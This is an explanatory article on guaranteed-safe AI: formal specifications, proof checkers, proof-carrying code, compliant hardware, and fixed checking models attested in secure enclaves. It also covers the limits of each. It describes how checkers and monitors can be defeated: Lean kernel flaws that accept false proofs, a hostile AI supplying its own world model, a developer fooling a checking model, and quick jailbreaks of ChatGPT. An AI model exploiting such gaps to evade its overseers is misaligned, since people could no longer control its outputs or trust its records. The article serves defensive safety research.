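# Guaranteed safe AI: checking model outputs with formal proofs and secure enclaves

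## What proofs, secure enclaves and output checkers are

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim at a quantitative guarantee, which is either a proof that an AI system keeps to stated rules or a reliable upper bound on the probability that it breaks them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named the family and defined it by three components: a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world), a safety specification (a precise statement of which outputs or effects are acceptable) and a verifier. The guarantee can cover the AI as a whole or its outputs one at a time. Checking outputs is attractive because nobody has to understand the AI, and large neural networks are opaque even to the people who train them. An output is a definite object, such as a piece of code or an order to a machine, and a separate program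 can inspect it before it has any effect.

### The basic arrangement

Take a machine that synthesises DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues count a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early targets for their approach. Suppose that an AI designs the sequences. The arrangement then runs as follows:

1. People write a specification, for instance that the machine must make no sequence on a given list of pathogens.
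2. The AI, which nobody trusts, proposes a sequence. In some versions of the scheme it must also supply a proof that the sequence meets the specification.
3. An output checker, which the AI has no means of altering, tests the proposal against the specification.
4. If the sequence passes, the checker releases it to the machine, together with a signed record of the check. If it fails, the machine does nothing.

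None of these steps depends on what the AI is trying to do. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) compare the idea to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails, whatever the cause. Their version restricts an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools. The agent can read files only inside one folder, call only the tools on an approved list, and take a limited number of steps. Any other request has no effect.

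With an output checker, safety depends on the checker being correct and on every output passing through it. If a synthesiser has a second, unguarded data port, a perfect checker on the first port does not make the synthesiser safer.

### Specifications and proofs

A formal specification is a statement in a language whose rules are exact enough to give it only one meaning. A specification for a file-compression program might say that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than 2³⁰ bytes gives back the original file. In symbols, *D*(*C*(*x*)) = *x* for every such file *x*, where *C* is compression and *D* is decompression. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write this way, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm in some cases.

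A formal proof is a finite string of symbols in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Checking one means confirming that each line obeys the rules. Finding one means searching through possible strings, and *k* available symbols give *kⁿ* strings of length *n*. The number of candidates therefore grows exponentially with length, while the work of checking one grows only in proportion to it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, cite a Metamath proof checker that takes about 300 lines of Python and can check any proof in the standard foundations of mathematics. Because checking a proof is so much easier than finding one, they conclude that an AI may write the code and the proof, but people must not let it control the proof checker.

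When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and he took about a year to repair it. In 2026, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The model worked for 11 days and produced 13 million lines, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader can rely on the result without reading those lines, but has to trust Lean and know that the theorem proved is really Fermat's. Anthropic checked the theorem's statement separately, using a tool that compared it with the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics.

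### Proof against testing, and the trusted base

A test tries particular cases. A proof covers every case that its assumptions admit, including cases that nobody thought of.

Testing can still support a numerical estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, so long as conditions stay the same. If human drivers become more aggressive around such cars, the estimate no longer holds. Sampling works less well against an adversary, who can choose the inputs. Users found ways around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its public release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

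Proofs depend on assumptions that can fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the programming blog kirancodes.me, describes an attack on a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. Over about 19 hours in April 2026, a Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times on inputs meant to break it. It found no memory faults in the proved code, partly because Lean's type system rules out many such faults before anyone proves a theorem. It did find a crash in the code that reads archive files, which no proof covered, and a memory fault in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on.

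The runtime belonged to what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. A smaller trusted base is better, but it always includes the proof checker. Lean keeps the final check in a small core program, the kernel. Even so, the release notes for 28 July describe a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one (Lean, 2026). A less serious kernel flaw, fixed six days earlier, was found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text.

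The developers fixed the kernel flaws within these releases, and a patch for the September flaw is in a release candidate. The flaws still matter to the argument. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, but a hostile AI would need only a checker that accepts a false proof. AI models already help people find such flaws. One defence is to run several checkers that different people wrote independently, because, as a presentation by Lean (2026) notes, a disagreement between them exposes errors that neither would catch alone. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the July flaw, but the flaw's discoverer showed that a single proof could exploit both that flaw and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

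### Secure enclaves and attestation

A proof about a program is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether a remote computer is running that program. The owner of a computer can normally read and change anything on it, so a company could promise to run a checker and then skip or replace it without its customers noticing. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), a joint project with the security company Mithril Security, describes the same problem with AI models, where a developer may train a model that meets safety requirements and then serve a different one, and outsiders cannot find out.

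A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or change the code and data inside it. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI describes it as an environment consisting only of memory and a processor, isolated from every other process on the same machine. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts the enclave's data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation. Phones use enclaves to protect fingerprint data, and cloud companies rent them to customers who do not want to trust the company's operating system. These customers must still trust the processor and its manufacturer, and known attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures when the Future of Life Institute built its demonstration.

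Remote attestation lets the hardware show a distant party which program is in the enclave, using two standard cryptographic tools, a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any character in the file changes, and nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given text, and that anyone can verify with the matching public key. The hardware hashes the program in the enclave and signs a statement containing the hash. The distant party can then compare this hash with the hash of the program it expects. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, leaves it to this distant party, which it calls the relying party, to decide whether to trust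 the machine.

For a checker, the signed statement can also contain a hash of the AI's input and output, which ties the record to one particular answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They tested it by altering a line of the checker's code, a byte of the signed statement, or the answer itself, and verification caught the change in all 210 trials. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference are a cryptographic alternative that needs no special hardware. They show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's weights, but Jin and colleagues think they require too much computation to be practical.

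### Two meanings of "unmodifiable"

Advocates of an unmodifiable checker may have in mind a proof checker or a trained model, and the two support very different promises.

When a sound proof checker accepts an output, the output meets the specification in every case that the description covers. The checker works mechanically. However, somebody must first write the specification in a formal language, and the checker will block even a harmless output if nobody has found a proof for it. Hand-written rules, such as Moon and Varshney's list of approved tools, are similar. A person can read them, and a proof can establish that the software applies them.

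A checking model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, stay fixed. Unlike a proof checker, it can read ordinary English and estimate whether a text would help a poisoner. But fixing the weights also fixes the model's mistakes. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the safety model Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of unsafe content, and only 59 per cent of what it flagged was in fact unsafe. Llama Guard 3 is a small model, and a better one would presumably miss less. Its guarantee would still be only an error rate measured on a sample, and like all test results, that rate is less reliable when an opponent picks the inputs. If anyone can download the fixed model, an opponent can more easily find inputs it misjudges by searching for them on his own machine.

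A proof checker differs from a checking model in that somebody can state, and prove, what its acceptance implies. Nobody can yet do that for a large neural network's judgement of a piece of prose. Determinism does not distinguish the two, because an operator can also run a checking model so that the same input always yields the same verdict.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If the DNA synthesiser has made a sequence and the signed record is valid, the record supports the claim that the right checker ran, unaltered, on that sequence. Attestation can show nothing more, and it can show this much only if the enclave was not compromised.

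A valid record doesn't show that the checker judged correctly. A proof checker can misjudge because of bugs like the ones in Lean, and a checking model has an error rate. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise a valid record as proof of safety. In their example, the developer of a financial news agent has learned to fool the checking model, so users receive false advice with a valid record.

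Even if the checker also made no error, the world may be no safer, because a sequence that appears on no list of pathogens can still be dangerous. Moon and Varshney name two gaps that remain even when a proof is valid: an effect can reach the world by a route the checker doesn't cover, and the written policy can fail to capture what people meant. Anthropic had an agreed statement of Fermat's Last Theorem to compare against, but no library contains an agreed statement of "harmless".

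The world model can be wrong as well. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps and below 1 per cent over 50,000, although the proof is equally valid in both cases.

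### Where the views divide

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to supply proofs for what it does, and they would require the makers of powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code with a proof of compliance. Dalrymple and colleagues share the aim but also accept weaker guarantees, such as a bound on the probability of harm. Supporters of running a fixed checking model in an enclave accept verdicts that aren't proven correct so that the checker can handle ordinary language. Jin and colleagues built a system that does this only in part, since its enclave held the program that called the checking model but the model itself ran on an outside service. Moon and Varshney formally verify only the software through which the AI acts, not its reasoning, so their guarantee doesn't cover lying or manipulation.

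Technical critics accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone can write specifications and world models good enough for the proofs to matter outside the computer. Opponents of a compulsory checker worry that if all powerful hardware must obey a checker, whoever writes the specification decides what every AI on that hardware is allowed to produce. Better technology would only strengthen this second objection.

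## The case for demanding a proof with every output

Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI systems to break into computers at least as well as the best human hackers, and they expect malicious people to run openly published models on any hardware they can get. They consider training a model to behave well worthwhile but too weak against these threats. They cite a result by Wolf and colleagues that if training reduces an unwanted behaviour without removing it, prompts can still bring it back. They therefore look for limits that hold however clever the attacker is. Mathematical proof is one such limit, and in *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) adds the laws of physics.

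### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies mainly on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. A program of this kind comes with a formal proof that it will meet a stated specification when run. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, and so doesn't need to trust the program's writer or even know who it is. The original applications proved modest properties such as type safety, which rules out mistakes like treating a piece of text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro think machine learning can now find proofs too complex for people to construct, which would make it possible to prove much larger claims.

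They split the work into four jobs: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and writing the proof. People write the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out, and AI does the other three jobs. AI still has no control over the proof checker. A hostile AI would gain as much from controlling the specification as from controlling the checker, since it could then prove something true but irrelevant. So people have to understand the specification and the checker, but they don't need to read the code or the proof. An operating system can also record which proofs it has checked, so each program needs checking only once.

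When the output is a program, its proof covers everything the program will do under the specification. An AI that outputs a single action has to supply a proof for that action but can itself remain a black box. Tegmark and Omohundro want both arrangements, though they would like the powerful AI systems people deploy to be proof-carrying programs themselves.

That wish excludes most of today's AI, because they consider the inside of a language model too messy to verify. They expect neural networks to do the learning and ordinary code to do the work afterwards. A network learns well because a computer can calculate how a small change to each weight would change its error, and then adjust all the weights together. After training, that advantage no longer matters, and the network is only one of many ways to run the same computation. Another AI could then study the network, work out its algorithm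 and rewrite it as code. Studying trained networks for this purpose is called mechanistic interpretability.

Tegmark describes a small demonstration in which he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automatic tool converted what the network had learned into Python code. They used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. But addition has an exact specification and an algorithm that children learn. Nobody knows whether a network's ability to hold a conversation relies on algorithms that simple. Tegmark guesses that most of the weights in a large language model store facts, which would leave a much smaller set of algorithms to extract and prove things about.

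Bayesian Investor's *provably safe ai* (2023), a generally favourable blog review, points out that if powerful hardware runs only proved code, it seems nobody can train a new neural network on it, because training means running a network about which nobody has proved anything. One solution is to prove instead that the training program releases no information about the network except through the process that checks its safety.

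### Hardware that waits for a proof

Proof-carrying code gives no protection on a machine that will also run code without a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore add provably compliant hardware, which acts only when a provable contract allows it. A provable contract is a rule that secure hardware checks before each action. They compare it to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out a transaction only if certain conditions hold. A provable contract might require a valid proof, or a signature from someone who holds the right key. Meta-contracts set in advance how people may create or change these contracts, for instance by a vote.

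They apply this to a bioterrorism case in which a group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under their scheme, the design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not operate without a proof of safety. If the attack needs all of these, a single sound contract stops it. This is a strength of the scheme, because no one specification has to catch everything. But it fails if the group can find an older synthesiser with no contract, which is one reason they want compliant hardware to be a compulsory worldwide standard.

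Some useful contracts are easy to state, such as that a chip works only inside a certain area or only until a certain date. A chip might also need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens that expire quickly, so that a regulator could shut it down by withholding them. A device would resist physical attack by carrying sensors and erasing its secret keys when they detected tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an attacker could deliberately trigger this defence to disable the device. Their statement that breaking a contract would be physically impossible describes a goal, since they list reliable sensors, a formal theory of tamper detection and compliant hardware itself among the problems still to solve.

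In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro gives a legal argument for such contracts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that equals people at most intellectual work. He expects it to get past computer security and hide its origins, which would weaken lawsuits as a deterrent because they deter only those a court can identify. A contract built into the hardware operates before any harm occurs, so nobody has to find a culprit.

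### The 2024 framework and its levels

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that included Tegmark and Omohundro and whose lead drafters were Joar Skalse and David Dalrymple of the British research agency ARIA, put these ideas into a wider framework that also admits probabilities. Their formal definition has four parts:

- A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing its next action, given everything it has observed and done so far.
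- A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns one or more probability distributions over what happens next.
- A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that the policy never breaks a certain rule.
- A verifier *V* computes or estimates that value.

The system is guaranteed safe if *V*(π, *m*) falls in a permissible range, say 0.999999 and above. The world model must also cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. Ideally, society should decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.

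In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a podcast interview with two of the group, Nora Ammann explains that the world model is best thought of as separate from the AI. The specification and the guarantee both refer to the world model, so a hostile AI that could supply its own could get any plan approved by describing a world in which the plan does no harm. Ben Goldhaber gives an example of the guarantee they hope for: a one-in-a-million chance that an AI's plans for a power network go outside the agreed tolerances. The group looks to civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

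Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. The three scales are independent, so entries in the same row of this table are not related.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
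| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against human-made ones | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests that fill templates at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical rules in which neural networks define some of the concepts | Automated search for failures from the outside |
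| 5 | None; the rule must hold in all possible worlds | Rules that AI assembles from parts that humans have audited | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | A complete encoding of everything humans might want | The searches of levels 5 and 6 combined |
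| 8 | – | – | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which a proof may show to be zero |
| 10 | – | – | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because a small program can read them. A checking model that applies rules in plain English has a specification at level 2, and a list of forbidden DNA sequences is at level 3. A high level in one column cannot make up for a low one in another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator is exact, but nobody understands the simulator.

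Reaching these verifier levels takes scarce expert labour, even for simple properties of software. Dalrymple and colleagues would give much of this work to an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns only from mathematics and computer science, so that none of its actions could much affect the world. In 2025 this was still a hope. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions", but adds that methods at the time could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

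They also make a political case for the framework. Outsiders can read and object to a written specification, but not to a procedure a company keeps private. Rival states could check each other's certificates even if they trust each other little, much as parties to nuclear treaties inspect each other's facilities. Once someone has paid for a good specification and verification method, applying them to the next system should cost less, whereas a developer has to repeat thorough tests for every new model.

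### Rules about outputs and rules about outcomes

A specification can restrict an AI's outputs or their consequences. Only a specification that restricts consequences needs a world model, as the DNA synthesiser example shows.

To enforce a rule that the machine must not make any sequence on a given list, the checker compares the proposed sequence with the list. Its verdict would be the same in every possible world, so the rule fits level 5 in the world-model column. Moon and Varshney's proof about an AI agent's tool requests also needs no world model, because it covers every request the agent could make.

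Suppose the rule is that the machine must make nothing that causes disease. Whether a sequence is harmless or deadly depends on facts about cells and immune systems. If those facts made the same sequence harmless in one possible world and deadly in another, a checker given only the sequence would return the same verdict in both. It would either release a deadly sequence in one world or block a harmless one in the other. To do better, it needs information about which world is real, which a world model supplies. In Dalrymple and colleagues' version of the DNA example, the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the AI has to show that the risk stays below a conservative bound.

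The checker doesn't need a world model if people do the modelling in advance. For example, biologists who compile a list of pathogens use their knowledge of disease to turn a rule about outcomes into a rule about outputs. This makes the proof easy, but safety still depends on the biologists' judgement, which no proof covers.

When an outcome depends on what people do, an accurate and readable model may be infeasible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model can instead specify a set of things a person might do, without predicting which they will do. The verifier must then show that the rule holds for every action in the set.

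### A toy example with insulin

This example uses invented numbers and is not medical guidance. An AI proposes doses of insulin, which lowers the glucose in a patient's blood. The patient's measured glucose is 180, accurate to within 10, so the true value is between 170 and 190. In the world model, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 50. The specification requires that glucose never fall below 70.

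The worst case combines the lowest possible starting value with the strongest possible effect. For a dose of *d* units, the lowest glucose the model allows is 170 − 50*d*.

- A dose of 1.8 units gives 170 − 90 = 80, and the checker releases it.
- A dose of 2.4 units gives 170 − 120 = 50, and the checker blocks it.

Any dose up to 2 units passes. One line of arithmetic covers every combination of starting value and sensitivity that the model allows, which no number of trials on sample patients could do.

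Suppose, however, that this patient is unusually sensitive and each unit lowers his glucose by 70. The approved dose of 1.8 units then lowers his glucose by 126. It falls to 44 if it starts at 170, far below the limit, and to 64 even if it starts at 190. The proof is still valid, because it shows that the dose is safe for every patient who fits the model, and this patient does not fit it.

The designers could have assumed that insulin has a stronger effect. With a maximum effect of 70 per unit, the checker would allow at most about 1.4 units, and with a maximum of 200 it would allow only half a unit. But a more cautious assumption increases the number of ordinary patients who get too little insulin. High glucose is harmful too, but the specification sets no upper limit on it, so a dose of zero always passes.

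Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system as it runs for signs that the world model is wrong. According to the model, glucose cannot fall below 80 after a dose of 1.8 units, so the meter cannot show less than 70. A lower reading would show that the model is wrong, but by then the true glucose level might already be below the limit.

### The allowance for a wrong model

The framework paper allows for such errors in its bound for a proved plan, (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the model's error rate per step and n is the number of steps. A pump that chose a dose every five minutes would complete 10,000 steps in about five weeks. Over that many steps, the bound is about 0.37 if ε is 0.0001 and about 0.99 if ε is 0.000001.

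The formula assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far, a condition Dalrymple and colleagues don't state. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability of a run without errors falls to 1 − *n*ε. For ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, that is zero, because every run could contain exactly one error. With ε at one in a million, both formulas give about 0.99, so the condition matters most when the guarantee is already weak.

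The true risk can also be much smaller than the formula suggests. If the model has the wrong figure for a patient's sensitivity, it is wrong at every dose, so the errors are concentrated in the same patients. If 1 per cent of patients are more sensitive than the model allows, the other 99 per cent are safe however many doses they take, but the formula 0.99ⁿ puts the chance of staying safe through 1,000 doses below one in 20,000. Some errors also do no harm. A patient with a sensitivity of 55 lies outside the model, but a dose of 1.8 units takes him from 170 to 71, which is just within the rule.

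The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from a proof. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which AI agents learned world models with a measurable error, and proposes that agents keep correcting these models as they work. An error measured in one setting may underestimate the error in another, which is the same weakness that made testing unsatisfactory. A designer who cannot reduce ε can reduce *n* by approving the system for a short period and verifying it again before it continues. This helps only if the new check uses fresh evidence about the model.

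Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models of open-ended settings. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That is a reasonable inference about what an AI could know, but it doesn't show that people could read and audit the model. They also argue, more convincingly, that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets others examine those beliefs.

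### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They support this with a theorem about first-order logic, the standard logic of statements about "all" and "some" objects. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that if a statement in this logic is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, then it can be proved from those axioms.

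It follows that if a safety property has no proof, it is false in at least one model. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. They conclude that there must be a way to violate the property, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

The theorem guarantees that a violating structure exists, but it may not be the actual machine or the actual patient. Nobody can prove from the insulin model that 2.4 units is safe, because the model allows a patient who starts at 170 and has a sensitivity of 50. The real patient might start at 190 with a sensitivity of 40, and he would end at a safe 94. The proof fails because the axioms describe a class of patients, and the dose is unsafe for another patient in that class.

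A stranger difficulty is that axioms about whole numbers can fail to prove that a safe program is safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a first-order theory with an infinite model also has unintended models. When the theory is about whole numbers, some of these models contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. Suppose a program searches all the proofs from a set of axioms for a contradiction and opens a valve if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the valve stays shut forever. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that consistent axioms with enough arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the valve stays shut. By the completeness theorem, there is then a model in which the valve opens after a number of steps larger than any ordinary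 number. No real machine takes that many steps, so no AI could exploit the violation.

The remark about finite states repairs the argument for a machine that the axioms describe completely. If the axioms fix every state and transition, all their models have the same structure as the machine, so a violation in a model is a violation by the machine. Gödel's theorem is then unnecessary, because someone could in principle check every path from the starting state for a violation, and the record of that search would be a proof. But a computer's inputs come from patients and laboratories, which no set of axioms describes completely.

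A proof that exists may also be too hard to find. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits and far too many to check one by one. Gumbau Mezquita notes that checking a single finite system is always possible in principle but intractable in the worst case. Practical proofs avoid enumeration by treating many cases together, as the insulin calculation does. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI to break long proofs into short ones. If a blind search for a proof of length 40 means trying 2⁴⁰ strings, about a trillion, then two searches for halves of length 20 need only about two million. The saving depends on knowing a useful halfway point, and finding one is much of the skill of proving theorems.

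Gumbau Mezquita argues in a single-author preprint that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI as safe and keep the certificate valid while the AI modifies itself. Part of his argument rests on Rice's theorem, according to which no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, answers an argument of this type: engineers study particular programs, and Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure settles every mathematical statement. Proof-carrying code takes advantage of this by making the AI look for programs it can prove safe, while the checker blocks the rest. A modified program would need a new proof before it could run. Gumbau Mezquita is right that this has a drawback, because some safe and useful programs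 will never run.

When a checker receives no proof, the output may be dangerous, the axioms may allow a danger that does not exist in reality, or the search may have stopped too early. Bayesian Investor makes a similar point: if people demand stricter properties than they need, a missing proof does not show that a system is dangerous. The completeness theorem therefore cannot establish that proof is the only path to control. The argument from a clever opponent is better, since people who cannot tell a safe output from a dangerous one have good reason to block both when a mistake could be catastrophic and waiting does little harm. That applies to a DNA synthesiser, which can wait, but an insulin pump or a self-driving car cannot simply stop. For such systems, Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can take over and bring the system to a safe state.

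## The case for a fixed checking model in a secure enclave

A proof checker needs rules written in a formal language, and nobody knows how to write many of the rules people want AI to follow that way. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". A historian, a cryptography student or a thief could send it. An output checker can read the answer as well as the request. A person could usually tell a history of bank security from working instructions for a theft, and a trained model often can too, but no one has expressed the difference in formal logic.

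Supporters of a fixed checking model want only a guarantee that the unaltered model examined the answer before the user saw it. The operator of an AI service has reasons to skip the check, since checking costs money and sometimes blocks an answer a customer wanted. Users can't simply inspect the service, because developers treat their instructions to the AI as trade secrets. Jin and colleagues add that when an agent works across many platforms, there may be no auditor whom everyone trusts.

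### How the hardware identifies the checker

Jin and colleagues get this guarantee from remote attestation, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, show how to extend it to a model's weights. Together, the two designs give this protocol:

1. The checker's publisher releases the source code of its program and a hash of the weights.
2. The operator loads the program into an enclave, and the hardware hashes it. This hash is the measurement *m*. The weights are so large that they usually arrive later, so the program hashes them itself. It stops if the result differs from the published hash, which the signed statement also contains.
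3. The AI answers the user's input *x* with a response *r*. If the checking model accepts the response, the program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and the hardware signs *m* and *d* together.
4. The user checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key, compares *m* with the published measurement, and recomputes *d* from the conversation.

If the hardware signed *m* alone, the operator could run the checker on a harmless text and attach the signed statement to some other answer. The comparison in step 4 is also of little use unless someone has read the program behind the published measurement. Schnabl and colleagues therefore publish the scripts that build the program, so anyone can rebuild it and confirm that the measurement matches.

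In Jin and colleagues' design, the AI loads after the hardware has taken the measurement, so the developer can keep the AI private. The user learns which checker ran but nothing about the AI.

A signed record doesn't expire, so an operator could respond to a repeated question with last month's answer and record, even if the publisher has since withdrawn the checker used. The usual remedy is for the user to add a new random number to each request, which the hardware also signs. Schnabl and colleagues leave this protection out of their description, though they call it important for real systems.

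### What two prototypes cost

Jin and colleagues built their prototype around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on its owner's behalf, with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. It ran in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, and users could request a signed record in a Telegram chat. The researchers tried two checks. Llama Guard 3 classified the safety of conversations from ToxicChat, a dataset of chatbot exchanges labeled for toxicity. Loki, a fact-checking program, checked answers to questions from the FacTool-KBQA dataset by extracting their factual claims and looking them up on the web. The table gives average times in seconds.

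| Step | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an answer (ToxicChat) | 2.05 | 2.83 | 38% |
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Writing an answer (FacTool-KBQA) | 1.93 | 2.41 | 25% |
| Loki check | 15.96 | 20.41 | 28% |

Signing took another tenth of a second, and verifying the record took five thousandths of a second. The percentages are rough because times varied widely. Loki's check adds more time than the enclave does, since it took about eight times as long as writing the answer even on an ordinary machine. It was also not very accurate, as about a quarter of what it accepted as factual was false.

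The enclave needed a machine with much more memory, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. That is 18.5 times as much, but still only about $140 a month instead of $8. Neither price includes running a checking model, because the prototype sent that work to an outside service.

Schnabl and colleagues ran a model inside an enclave to attest a safety test of the main model. They loaded the model, the test program and the test questions into the enclave together, and the hardware signed a statement linking the hashes of all three to the score, to be published in a public log. When a user later talks to the model, each signed record links the prompt and answer to the model's hash and that score. The questions stay secret, which stops a developer from training the model on them.

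Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight. In the enclave it produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 200-word answer would take more than two minutes. An uncompressed version on a graphics processor produced 202 tokens per second. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, a factor of about 48. The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, but that figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave multiplied the cost by a further 2.2. Most of the extra cost therefore came from not using a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold on graphics processors that support enclaves. Slow output would matter less for a checking model, because its verdict can be a single word, but it would still have to process the whole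 answer.

The same method could attest how often a checking model fails a secret test. Showing users this error rate would partly address Jin and colleagues' worry that people will mistake a valid record for proof of safety. However, the score has to be for the weights that are deployed. Schnabl and colleagues let a provider test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the first came from the second. In their tests, the compressed model scored 51 per cent on a general-knowledge quiz and the full one 59, so one model's score is only an estimate of the other's.

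Their design also allows the weights to stay secret, so a dishonest developer couldn't practise on a private copy the way he can with Jin and colleagues' open-source checker. But the public would then have to rely on the attested score, because outsiders couldn't run their own tests.

Jin and colleagues name further limits. The AI runs in the same enclave as the checker, but the measurement doesn't cover the AI, so a flaw in the program might let it run commands there and bypass the check. They suggest loading only the agent's written instructions and no code. Users must also trust Amazon and every outside service the program calls. Since few users can judge a checker themselves, Jin and colleagues expect them to rely on researchers to determine which ones are good enough.

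### Whether Gödel's theorem defeats every guardrail

Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, claims that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. He published the argument in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST presents it as a mathematical proof. Most of the paper is about filters on prompts, but he extends the analysis to systems that check outputs instead.

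His proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by putting harmless text in front of it.
2. Pick a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. So there are forbidden prompts that no program of that size can print.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof that some particular prompt *x* is one of these. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that *x*.
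4. This search program consists of some fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write. For *n* = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits and yet prints *x*, which contradicts what the checker verified.

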